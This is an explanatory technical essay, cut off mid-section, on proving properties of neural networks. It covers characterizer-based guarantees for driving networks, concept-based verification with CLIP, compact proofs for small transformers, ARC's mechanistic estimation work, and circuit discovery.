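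For some other properties, they did not reach a proof. A characterizer they trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network that reduces an image to a few numbers discards information those numbers don't depend on, so the late layers no longer contain information about neighbouring traffic.

The choice of layer therefore involves a trade-off. A late layer keeps the proof small, but it is likely to retain only properties that affect the output. An earlier layer would retain more, but there would be more layers to verify. If the late activations contain no information about whether a car is alongside, no characterizer can help. Any activations that occur with an empty lane could then also occur with a car in it, so the network could satisfy "never move right if there is a car on the right" only by never moving right at all.

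*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) had already used this requirement as its example for a highway motion predictor. Such a requirement is much easier to state when the network's inputs are objects rather than pixels. In their paper on *nn-dependability-kit*, the software the Audi proof builds on, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) describe a network that chooses which car an adaptive cruise control should follow. Its inputs are the positions of up to ten detected vehicles, so "never choose an empty slot" is a constraint on the inputs, and nobody has to train a characterizer. The risk of a mistaken label then lies with the separate network that detects the vehicles.

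### When the characterizer makes mistakes

Cheng and colleagues also consider a characterizer that is sometimes wrong. They divide all inputs into four cells, with probabilities α, β, γ and the remainder. Here is the table with invented numbers:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer outputs 1 | α = 18% | β = 3% |
| Characterizer outputs 0 | γ = 2% | 77% |

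The proof covers the top row. The bottom right cell doesn't matter, because the property applies only when the road bends right. The remaining cell, γ, covers the right bends that the characterizer misses. The paper concludes that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, here 98%, provided that the network doesn't steer far left on any right bend in the training data that the characterizer missed.

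The 98% figure is correct across all inputs, since at most 2% of them can be right bends on which the network steers far left. But right bends make up 20% of inputs, and the characterizer misses 2 of those 20 percentage points, so **the guarantee does not cover one in ten right bends**.

The gap between the two figures grows as the condition gets rarer. If only 1% of images showed a right bend, a characterizer that always output 0 would have γ = 1%, and the formula would give a guarantee of 99%. Yet the proof would be vacuous, leaving every right bend unprotected. The miss rate γ/(α + γ) is therefore the number to report, with or without 1 − γ beside it.

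The false alarms in β can make the claim impossible to prove, though they don't weaken it. If the characterizer outputs 1 on a sharp left bend, the guarantee holds only if the network does not steer far left there, even though steering far left may be correct.

The characterizer may also tend to miss bends on the same images where the network steers wrongly, because its output and the steering output rely on the same late activations. If glare or snow keeps the early layers from detecting a bend, the characterizer is likely to output 0 and the network is likely to steer wrongly. The guarantee then holds, but only because its condition is false.

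### Later uses of networks in specifications

One response to shared errors is to detect the condition with a separate network. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose training a second network to recognise, say, stop signs, and proving that whenever it detects one, the driving network outputs "decelerate". They call the second network a specification network and recommend training it on different data, preferably with a different architecture. It can detect things that the driving network ignores, which would solve the problem with adjacent lanes. But A is then no longer a feature of the network under test, and because both networks start from the pixels, the verifier can't skip the early layers of either.

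Xie and colleagues ran small experiments. The traffic-sign images measured 16 by 16 pixels, and the networks had three hidden layers, with 12 neurons per layer in the network under test and 5 per layer in the specification network. The property to prove was that whenever the specification network detects a given sign, the other network outputs the same sign. The verifier proved this for every traffic-sign network. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every run except one, which exceeded the time limit. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs. A specification network that rarely or never detects its sign would also make the property easy to prove, and the paper doesn't report how accurate these networks were.

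They also ran into unrealistic counterexamples, so they restricted the domain to images that an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, reproduces closely. In a test on digits, the counterexamples then looked like digits instead of random noise. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, go further and generate the images. They compress pictures from a driving simulator into short lists of numbers and divide the space of these lists into regions, such as "left", based on the steering action paired with each picture. A decoder turns any point in a region back into an image for the controller, and the verifier treats decoder and controller as one network. Such a proof applies to camera images only as far as the decoder can reproduce them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep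 Learning* (2025) also puts generative networks into specifications, and acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification.

Other researchers kept the condition inside the network but changed the readout, for instance by taking a concept's direction from a vision-language model. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes attaching linear classifiers to several layers, because simple visual concepts may be easiest to read in early layers and fade in later ones. This allows conditions with several parts, such as "if the sign is red and octagonal, the output is a stop sign". The paper outlines a search for small changes to an image that make the network violate the rule, but doesn't yet include experiments. Such a search can't prove the rule, but any violation it finds is an actual image, which the Audi method can't guarantee.

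The first version of VNN-LIB required users to merge two networks into one file to verify a property involving both, so the verifier checked a different file from the one that ran in the car. Roy and colleagues now allow several networks in a single query.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), including Neider, who also worked on specification networks, make a more cautious proposal in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They argue that later components should not treat a perception network's predictions as certain. They want each prediction to come with an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and they want the network to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. A monitor can then hand control to a simpler, verified controller. In the example above, if the characterizer answered "unknown" on half of the right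 bends it now misses, the miss rate would fall from 10% to 5%, but handovers would become more frequent.

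## An image classifier: if it says truck, wheels must outweigh ears

Cheng and colleagues needed people to label road images to train the characterizer before they could prove anything about right-hand bends. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid this step by taking the meaning of each concept from text. They use CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to study ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes, including truck, car, cat and frog. One property they try to prove is that whenever ResNet18 outputs "truck", its activations indicate wheels more strongly than ears.

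The condition is the network's own output, "truck", so only the conclusion, that wheels outweigh ears, depends on interpreting the activations. The label errors that matter are therefore false positives, in which the activations indicate wheels over ears but the picture shows no wheels.

### The specification language

Mangal and colleagues write such properties in a small language called Con_spec, which has two kinds of basic statement. A strength predicate such as *wheels > ears* is true of an image if the readout for wheels is higher than the readout for ears. The statement *predict(truck)* is true if the classifier outputs "truck". Users can combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", which is enough to express an implication:

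**predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears**

The language also allows concepts in the condition. An image "has" a concept if that concept is stronger than every other concept on a chosen list. One can then require that any image that has *metallic* and *wheels* but not *ears* be classified as a truck or a car.

Comparing two concepts avoids having to choose a threshold for each. But *wheels > ears* is a weaker claim than "there are wheels", since one of the two readouts will usually be higher even in a picture that shows neither.

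### Concept directions from captions

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each produces a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. Training on pairs of images and captions makes the two embeddings of a matching pair point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

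Mangal and colleagues get a direction for *metallic* by inserting the word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", running them through the text encoder, and averaging the results. This requires no labelled images.

The wheels direction is in CLIP's embedding space, but the activations to interpret are ResNet18's. Mangal and colleagues connect the two with an affine map, z = Mw + d, where w is the list of 512 activations that enter ResNet18's last layer. They choose M and d to make z as close as possible, on average, to CLIP's embedding of the same image. On test images, the map explains 78.6% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings. The readout for wheels is the cosine similarity between z and the wheels direction.

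The map is part of the readout, so a proof about the readout remains valid even if the map fits poorly. However, a poor fit makes it more likely that the readout doesn't measure wheels.

### From images to a linear program

Proving the property for a set of images normally requires reasoning about all of ResNet18. Mangal and colleagues prove that a specification holds for every image in a set if and only if it holds for every list of activations w that those images produce. Like Cheng and colleagues' lemma, this theorem lets the verifier ignore the earlier layers, which removes most of the work.

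Nobody can describe exactly which activations all truck images produce, so the verifier uses a box that contains many of them. A counterexample found in this box may again not correspond to any image.

The next step is to express "the class is truck" in terms of w. ResNet18's last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The output is "truck" when the truck score is at least as high as each of the nine others, which gives nine linear inequalities.

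The comparison of cosines looks harder, because each cosine involves dividing by the length of z, which is not linear in w. Let q₁ and q₂ be the wheels and ears directions, scaled to length one. The predicate *wheels > ears* fails when

z·q₂ / ‖z‖ ≥ z·q₁ / ‖z‖.

Both sides have the same positive divisor, so it cancels, leaving z·(q₂ − q₁) ≥ 0. Since z = Mw + d, this is a single linear inequality in the activations.

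A linear programming solver can now find the activations in the box that satisfy the nine class inequalities and maximize z·(q₂ − q₁). If the maximum is negative, the guarantee holds. If it is positive, it is the size of the worst violation. Each linear program took at most a few seconds to solve.

An invented example with two activations shows what such a proof looks like. Suppose w₁ and w₂ lie between 0 and 1, the truck score exceeds the cat score by 2w₁ − w₂ − 0.5, and the wheels readout exceeds the ears readout by w₁ − w₂ + 0.2. The guarantee fails at (0.75, 1), where the network can output "truck" but ears exceed wheels by 0.05. If w₂ never exceeds 0.8, the guarantee holds, because

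w₁ − w₂ + 0.2 = ½(2w₁ − w₂ − 0.5) + ½(0.8 − w₂) + 0.05.

The first bracket is at least 0 when the output is "truck", and the second is at least 0 inside the smaller box, so the wheels readout is at least 0.05 higher than the ears readout. For ResNet18, the solver searches for the same kind of weighted sum, with nine class inequalities and 1,024 limits on the activations.

### What the solver could prove

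The pictures came from RIVAL10, a dataset of 26,000 images in which people have marked 18 attributes, such as wheels, ears and tail. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. For trucks, the relevant attributes were wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall. Pairing each of these six with each of the 12 other attributes gives 72 strength predicates for trucks, and the ten classes together give 522. The solver tested only predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images.

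Mangal and colleagues drew the domain in three ways:

- a box around the activations of all images that the network classified as trucks
- a box around only the correctly classified ones
- several smaller boxes (11 for trucks and 10 for cars), each around images that produced a similar pattern of neuron activity.

On the largest truck box, *rectangular > patterned* had the smallest violation, while *wheels > colored-eyes* had a large one. Restricting the box to correctly classified images reduced the violation for every predicate, for both cars and trucks. The reduction is weak evidence about the network, because the restricted box lies inside the original one and its worst violation therefore can't be larger.

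Violations were lower still in the smaller boxes, and different predicates held in different boxes. Every predicate held in two truck boxes and one car box, but each of those boxes contained the activations of only one image, so each proof established no more than running the network on that image would have. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

Some of the failures on the large box may be genuine. A predicate can pass the 95% filter and still be false for around 100 of the roughly 2,000 truck images in the training set. If the network classifies one of those as a truck, that image is a counterexample, and any tighter region around the same images would still include it.

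Other failures probably come from the shape of the domain. Without limits on the activations, the nine class inequalities could imply *wheels > ears* only if the difference between the two readouts were a weighted sum of the nine score differences. This is very unlikely with 512 activations, so the proof also has to rely on the limits. In the worst case, every activation takes its least favourable value at once. If each could contribute 0.01 to a violation, the total would be 5.12, whereas 512 independent contributions of that size with random signs would typically total about 0.23. Limits on the differences between activations, like those Cheng and colleagues used, would exclude some of these extreme combinations and keep the problem linear.

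The box also leaves out some real images. A new truck picture has at most about a one in a thousand chance of falling outside the range of 2,000 earlier ones on any given activation, but with 512 activations, the chance of falling outside on at least one could be as high as a half.

Mangal and colleagues also tested CLIP itself as a classifier, using boxes that extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the mean of each class. They found counterexamples to every predicate they tested for trucks and cars. The violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest. Cancelling the length of z leaves each violation equal to a difference in cosine similarity multiplied by that length, so violations can exceed 2, the maximum difference between two cosines, and are hard to compare across boxes.

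Even the largest of these boxes may contain few real images. If the 512 coordinates were independent and normally distributed, fewer than one image in ten billion would have all of them within two standard deviations of their means. Real coordinates are correlated, so the true share is higher. A box that contains few real images can still contain counterexamples.

### A dependence within one layer

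The guarantee describes how the class is related to the wheels and ears readouts. The class and the readouts are calculated separately from the same 512 activations, and ResNet18 never computes the readouts, so it can't use them to choose a class. The proof therefore doesn't support Mangal and colleagues' view that a low violation suggests the network is classifying trucks for the "right" reasons.

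The proof depends on the last layer, the map to CLIP, the concept directions and the box, but not on any earlier layer. If someone replaced the earlier layers with ones that sent pictures of cats to random points in the box, the same proof would still show that the wheels readout is higher than the ears readout whenever the output is "truck".

A guarantee across layers, by contrast, constrains what the network does with the earlier layer's activations. In the two-input network worked through above, the proof had to follow the computation from A's activations through the next layer to B, so changing the weights in between could have invalidated the proof.

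Dankworth and Schwalbe propose reading concepts from earlier layers, which would turn the truck property into a guarantee across layers. The 2026 version of their paper adds experiments with their search for violations. In one test, they pasted a small coloured rectangle into the traffic-sign images of each class so networks could learn to rely on it. They then retrained the networks on altered images that violated rules about the signs. A vision transformer retrained this way reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.939, compared with 0.926 after retraining on ordinary adversarial images. They also warn that a network can satisfy such rules vacuously.

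To find out whether a concept affects the class, researchers have to intervene. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, whose team includes Mangal and two of his earlier co-authors, do this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). They erase concepts from the activations and check whether the class changes, looking for small sets of concepts that preserve the class when every other concept in a vocabulary of 150 to 300 is erased. For some pictures of ships, keeping *harbour* alone was enough to preserve the class.

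By their definition, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the class stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. With 300 concepts there are far too many combinations to check, so they test only the case in which all the others are erased, and assume that restoring a concept never changes the class. When they tested this by restoring random concepts to sets that had passed, the class stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the network and the images. The results are therefore evidence of a causal effect on particular images, but they don't prove that the concepts are sufficient.

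### Whether the readouts measure wheels and ears

Mangal and colleagues validated their readouts by checking how often test images of each class satisfied the predicates chosen for that class. The rates for trucks were consistently high, except for predicates involving text. But a wheels readout that measured only how much an image resembles a truck would also pass this check, and it would make the guarantee easier to prove. A better test, which RIVAL10's annotations make possible, would compare the readout on trucks with visible wheels and trucks with hidden wheels.

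In two of the paper's examples, the readout does not match the picture. ResNet18 classified a plane as a ship, although CLIP recognised the plane when given the image directly. When Mangal and colleagues mapped ResNet18's activations into CLIP's space, CLIP's classifier also gave "ship". The same happened with a picture of a ship that ResNet18 classified as a frog. The readouts in these cases reflect ResNet18's mistake, so they are likely to agree with its output.

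In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is with the same networks and dataset. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. When given the mapped activations, CLIP's classifier also chose a wrong class for 61 of the 145. It chose the correct class for the other 84, so the concept readouts might have exposed the error on those images.

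Hu and colleagues attacked ResNet18 by altering test images almost imperceptibly until it misclassified all of them. For the images it then classified as trucks, most of the relevant truck predicates held. An attacker who gets a cat classified as a truck can therefore also make the activations indicate wheels over ears, so the guarantee still holds but gives no protection against the attack.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that compares an image's pattern of strength predicates with the patterns typical of correct and incorrect classifications. They report that it detects misclassifications with about 80% accuracy. But their detailed results give an overall detection rate of 16.3%, even though the rate for every class is at least 50%, so it is unclear how well the monitor works. A proof can also make this kind of monitor less useful. If *predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears* holds throughout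 a region, checking whether *wheels > ears* can't reveal a false "truck" there.

The gap between image and text embeddings may also cause label errors. Canizales and colleagues note that CLIP places the two in separate parts of its space, and they subtract the average embedding of each kind before comparing them. Mangal and colleagues compare the embeddings directly. If the average image lies closer to captions about wheels than to captions about ears, direct comparison favours *wheels > ears* for every picture, including pictures of cats.

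Canizales and colleagues also tested whether erasing a concept in CLIP's space removes it from the vision model. They used images that show wheels but no ears, and a separate wheels probe trained on labelled images. The probe's average output was 0.92 on the original activations, 0.79 after they erased *wheels*, and 0.84 after they erased *ears*. Erasing *wheels* therefore left most of the wheels signal in place, and erasing *ears*, an unrelated concept, lowered the probe's output more than half as much. Some of both decreases may come from mapping the activations to CLIP's space and back.

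One way to handle such mismatches is to include them in the proof. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) do this for CLIP's own classifications in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*. They use two captions to define a gradual change, such as making a dumpling more triangular, and rotate the image's embedding from one caption towards the other. Along this path, the difference between any two class scores is A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where φ is the angle of rotation, so they can calculate exactly where the class changes. In their example, the classification of a picture changes from gyoza to samosa 77% of the way along.

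They then suppose that the true embedding may differ from the calculated one by up to δ. The predicted class is still certain if its score exceeds every other score by more than δ times the distance between the two class directions. The same reasoning applies to the truck guarantee. If the mapped activations were always within δ of CLIP's own embedding, a margin of more than δ‖q₁ − q₂‖ in z·(q₁ − q₂) would ensure that CLIP's embedding also scores wheels above ears.

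This requires a value of δ that holds for every image in the domain, but R² describes only the average fit. Yang and colleagues calculate results for a range of δ values and don't estimate δ from data either. They also compared their paths with sequences of real photographs. The share of the path on which the class stayed the same differed by an average of 26.8 percentage points for changes of viewpoint in aircraft pictures, and didn't differ for several other kinds of change.

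## A transformer that finds the largest number: how much explanation a proof needs

The driving and truck proofs did not explain how the networks worked, but they covered only the last few layers. Jason Gross claims that proofs of reasonable size require understanding the network, a claim that matters more when a proof covers the whole network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this claim on a transformer small enough to check exhaustively, so they could compare proofs that use an explanation of the model with one that uses none.

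### The task and the property

In the Max-of-K task, the model receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. "The largest number" has an exact definition, so there is no risk of a label error.

The transformer has a single layer with one attention head and no ReLUs. The head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the four numbers. The model adds this average to the vector for the last number in the sequence, turns the result into 64 scores, and outputs the number with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

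The property to prove is that a model's accuracy over all sequences is at least some value b. Each proof sorts the sequences into groups, and all sequences in a group are counted as errors unless the model is proved to answer every one of them correctly. Within the groups where this is proved, a strict implication holds that if the largest number is m, the output is m. The accuracy bound isn't itself an implication, but it comes from counting the sequences for which this implication is proved.

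A proof strategy consists of a program that computes b from the model's weights and a theorem that, for any model with this architecture, b never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program does. The theorem holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the model, but the bound will then be low.

### How the model finds the largest number

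Gross and colleagues split the model's computation into three paths. The first determines which numbers the head attends to, and it favours larger ones. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one smaller. For the sequence 10, 50, 48, 3, this gives 50 about 92% of the weight and 48 almost all of the rest.

The second path copies the number that receives attention, raising its score about 22 points above the others on average. Copying is unreliable for the smallest six or seven numbers, but one of them is the largest in the sequence only about 0.01% of the time. The third path runs directly from the last number to the output and has little effect. The order of the numbers hardly matters either.

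### From checking every sequence to using the explanation

The exhaustive proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy at a cost of about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

A second proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, uses the fact that attention takes an average. If the largest number and the last number are fixed, a mixture of other numbers can do no more harm than repeating the most harmful one. So the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, and there are fewer than 64³ (about 262,000) ways to choose them. It also assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the bound only slightly because order has little effect. The proof guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy and takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than the exhaustive proof.

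The other 100 strategies need even less computation, because they never go through all combinations of three numbers. For numbers well below the largest, they assume the worst case, relying on the head paying such numbers very little attention. If another number is too close to the largest, they count the sequence as an error. A proof that did this for every sequence containing a number one to four below the largest would count about 23% of all sequences as errors.

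Here are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check three numbers at a time (cubic) | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, without the averaging step described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with a simplified table of attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
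| Same, without multiplying out the matrices behind the table | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The averaging step shows how an explanation can tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose the model answers correctly when p + q is positive. Both p and q depend on the largest number, and q also depends slightly on the last one. Say p ranges from 0 to 10, and q always lies between 2 − p and 4 − p, so the sum is at least 2. A proof that takes the worst value of each separately gets 0 for p and −8 for q, so it can't show that the sum is positive. If the proof first subtracts the average of q, which is 3 − p, from q and adds it to p, the first part becomes exactly 3 and the remainder of q is at least −1. The bound is now 2, the best possible. We can predict that this step will help only if we know that q varies mainly with the largest number.

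How a proof bounds the leftover from a simplification can matter even more. When Gross and colleagues simplified the direct path and bounded the leftover using a standard matrix decomposition alone, they could prove only 0.0003% accuracy, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A better bound on the same leftover raised the provable accuracy to 63.3% with about the same amount of arithmetic.

They repeated the experiment on 604 more models, with K equal to 5, 10 and 20. On models that choose among 64 numbers, the cubic proof took under two minutes and gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%. For K = 20, the exhaustive proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes about 2²⁹ operations, only 16 times as many as for K = 4.

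### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting the values it looks up instead of explaining. The exhaustive proof treats the model as a table of 64 scores for each sequence, or about a billion values in total. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 values unexplained, and the shorter proofs leave between about 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore tend to use more understanding. This partly follows from how understanding is measured, though, because a proof that looks up fewer values also tends to do less arithmetic.

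The researchers couldn't find a substantially shorter proof for the copying path, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the weights do the copying. The model has to copy 64 different numbers through vectors of length 32, so the numbers can't all have perpendicular directions.

A proof can also reveal something about the model. For example, replacing the direct path's effect with its average over all possible last numbers barely changes the bound, so the path's effect hardly depends on the last number. But Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

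More accurate explanations also gave better bounds. According to the explanation, attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. If this were exactly true, the 64-by-64 table of attention scores would consist of one simple pattern. In the trained models, that pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Among proofs that rely on this simplification, the bound was tighter when this ratio was higher, even though the proofs were equally long. In one family of proofs, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

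Across all the strategies, the trend reverses, and proofs that use more understanding give worse bounds. This is because researchers use the understanding to shorten the proof, and with each simplification they replace details with worst-case assumptions.

### Many small errors at their worst

Gross and colleagues identify these discarded details as the main obstacle to scaling the method, a problem they call compounding structureless noise. The leftover parts of the weights look random, and their effects mostly cancel when the model runs, but a proof can't rely on that cancellation.

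Suppose an error of size 1 in each of 32 activations passes through four 32-by-32 tables of weights in a row, where every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, chosen at random. Each output adds up 32 terms of size 0.1, so in the worst case the error grows by a factor of 3.2 per table. Because the signs are random, the error typically shrinks to about 0.57 of its previous size instead. After four tables, the worst-case bound is about 105, while the typical error is about 0.1.

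The table of attention scores in Max-of-K is also a product of four main matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the real error and the accuracy bound became trivial. Multiplying the matrices first avoids this because the bound then accounts for errors that cancel, but it takes more computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel.

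### Whether a narrower claim is cheaper

The proposal for conditional feature guarantees was to leave the mechanism between A and B unexplained. In these experiments, Gross and colleagues could compensate for a missing explanation only with more computation or a looser bound. An implication is also stronger than an accuracy bound, because it allows no exceptions. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of sequences uncertified, although the models answer nearly all of them correctly. Turning that proof into an implication requires removing those sequences from the domain.

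But this doesn't show that a short proof *must* use an explanation. Gross and colleagues designed all 102 strategies themselves, and an automated verifier, which needs no explanation, might find a short proof they missed. An implication can also be a much weaker claim than "the model is accurate", which may make it easier to prove.

A narrower condition isn't enough by itself to make an exhaustive check practical. "If 63 is in the sequence, the output is 63" covers only 6% of sequences when K is 4, so checking all of those takes much less computation than checking every sequence. When K is 20, it covers 27%, and an exhaustive check would still take about 2¹⁴⁶ operations.

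Starting in the middle of the network helps more. Let A be the weight that the attention head gives to the largest number, and suppose we want to prove that if A is at least 0.9, the output is that number. To use invented figures, say that copying any number puts its score at least 15 points above every other score, that attending to a different number can put the largest number at most 30 points behind, and that position and the direct path can reduce its lead by at most 5 points. The largest number then wins by at least 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 30 − 5 = 5.5 points. A verifier can establish such figures from a few small tables, without considering how the head computes its attention weights.

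This guarantee is easy to prove because it leaves out half of the mechanism. It doesn't establish that the largest number gets 90% of the attention weight, and it doesn't cover sequences where another number close to it takes too much. The idea for A also came from reverse engineering. Still, the guarantee fits the proposal, since the researcher has to know what the attention weight means but can leave the rest of the proof to arithmetic.

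### Finding the second-largest number

The Max-of-K models are unusually simple. Gross and colleagues planned to extend their method to one-layer transformers with ReLUs that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Other researchers have tried to fully explain networks trained on modular addition and on group operations (more general rules for combining two elements of a set). But according to the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, the field is still not close to fully understanding networks with even a few hundred parameters.

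*AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the *second*-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few neurons after each. For a network with 10 parameters that reads two numbers, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights alone, very close to the measured rate. ARC also has a more or less complete explanation of a network with 32 parameters.

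ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons that is 95.3% accurate. It worked out roughly what five neurons compute, and used the idea to hand-build a different network that reaches 99%. But most of the other neurons have too many connections to separate in this way, and ARC couldn't turn its partial explanation into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

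But partial knowledge may be enough to prove a narrow implication. In this network, neurons 2 and 4 are almost isolated from the rest. If we round their weights to whole numbers, their sum s is always the largest number so far (or 0 if none is positive). When a new number x arrives, neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − s). So if neuron 4 is active, the newest number is larger than every earlier one. This proof takes one line and doesn't involve the other 14 neurons. A proof for the real weights would have to limit the size of the inputs, bound the effect of the small leftover connections, and require neuron 4 to exceed that bound. This is much easier than explaining the accuracy of the whole network, but it still requires understanding how the two neurons work.

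### Estimating typical behaviour instead

In the example with four tables, the worst-case error was about a thousand times the typical error. Someone who needs only the typical error can avoid the problem by treating the leftover terms as independent. Gross and colleagues suggest this approach, and ARC, which funded their work, has made it the centre of its research.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates that come from a network's structure and don't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. It calls such estimates mechanistic, though it has no formal definition of the word. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, when the only available explanation suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the hundred known outputs but use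 an average of 0 for all other inputs, until it is given an explanation that supports a different value.

ARC expects the explanation to be a formal object, perhaps as large as the network, that an algorithm reads, so it doesn't have to make sense to people. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can always be at least as accurate as random sampling using the same amount of computation.

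ARC has confirmed a version of this for networks with *random* weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of layers like those described at the start. The method resembles bound propagation, but carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of a region. It tracks the mean of each activation, how activations vary together, and further statistics that measure how far the distribution is from normal.

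They prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested the method on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. For the same amount of arithmetic, its squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

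The method has a larger advantage on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would nearly always include no such event. Violations of a conditional feature guarantee, where A is in S but B is outside T, should also be rare. If the method worked on trained networks, it could estimate how often violations happen, which would support the probabilistic reading of "B given A".

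It could not support the implication, however low the estimated rate. The estimate also depends on unproven assumptions. In one of ARC's examples, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, but if they always occur together, it is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Wu and colleagues' error guarantee is also an average over random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

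Trained networks remain the main gap. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make certain higher-order statistics important, and the current method wouldn't identify and track them. ARC hopes to identify them by watching the network as it trains. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says there isn't yet "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand."

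Depth is a problem even for random networks, so ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a contest with $100,000 in prizes for better estimators. Its final phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, and submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

In *returning to arc*, ARC's new executive director thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is about as tractable as training the networks. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

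## Circuits in vision models that provably match the whole network

Two neurons were enough to prove a narrow implication in the 16-neuron network from *AlgZoo*, but someone first had to notice that they were almost isolated from the rest. Circuit discovery is the systematic search for such subsets, called circuits, each of which reproduces one of the network's behaviours on its own. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits that provably match the whole network over a continuous region of inputs. Proving that one feature implies another then requires reasoning about fewer components.

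### What sampling leaves unproved

To test a circuit, researchers must replace the activations outside it with other values, because later layers still need inputs. This is called patching, and common replacements are zero, the average activation over a dataset, and the activation from a run on a different input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network. ACDC, a well-known automated method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), starts with the whole network and tests connections one at a time, removing each one if the output on a sample of inputs barely changes without it.

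The evidence for a circuit is usually an average over sampled inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a standard score that is 0 when every component is patched and 1 when the circuit performs as well as the model on average. Suppose the model scores 4 on each of two prompts, the circuit scores 2 and 6, and the fully patched model scores 0 on both. The circuit and the model both average 4, so the circuit gets a perfect 1 even though it disagrees with the model on both prompts. Even exact agreement on every sampled input would not prove that the circuit matches the model on other inputs.

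The result also depends on the patching rule. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) built its circuits by patching in activations from other prompts. With average activations instead, two circuits for a code documentation task scored 0.00, while another still scored 0.92. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits that work with average activations but fall short on a stricter test that varies the replaced values.

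### Agreement over a region

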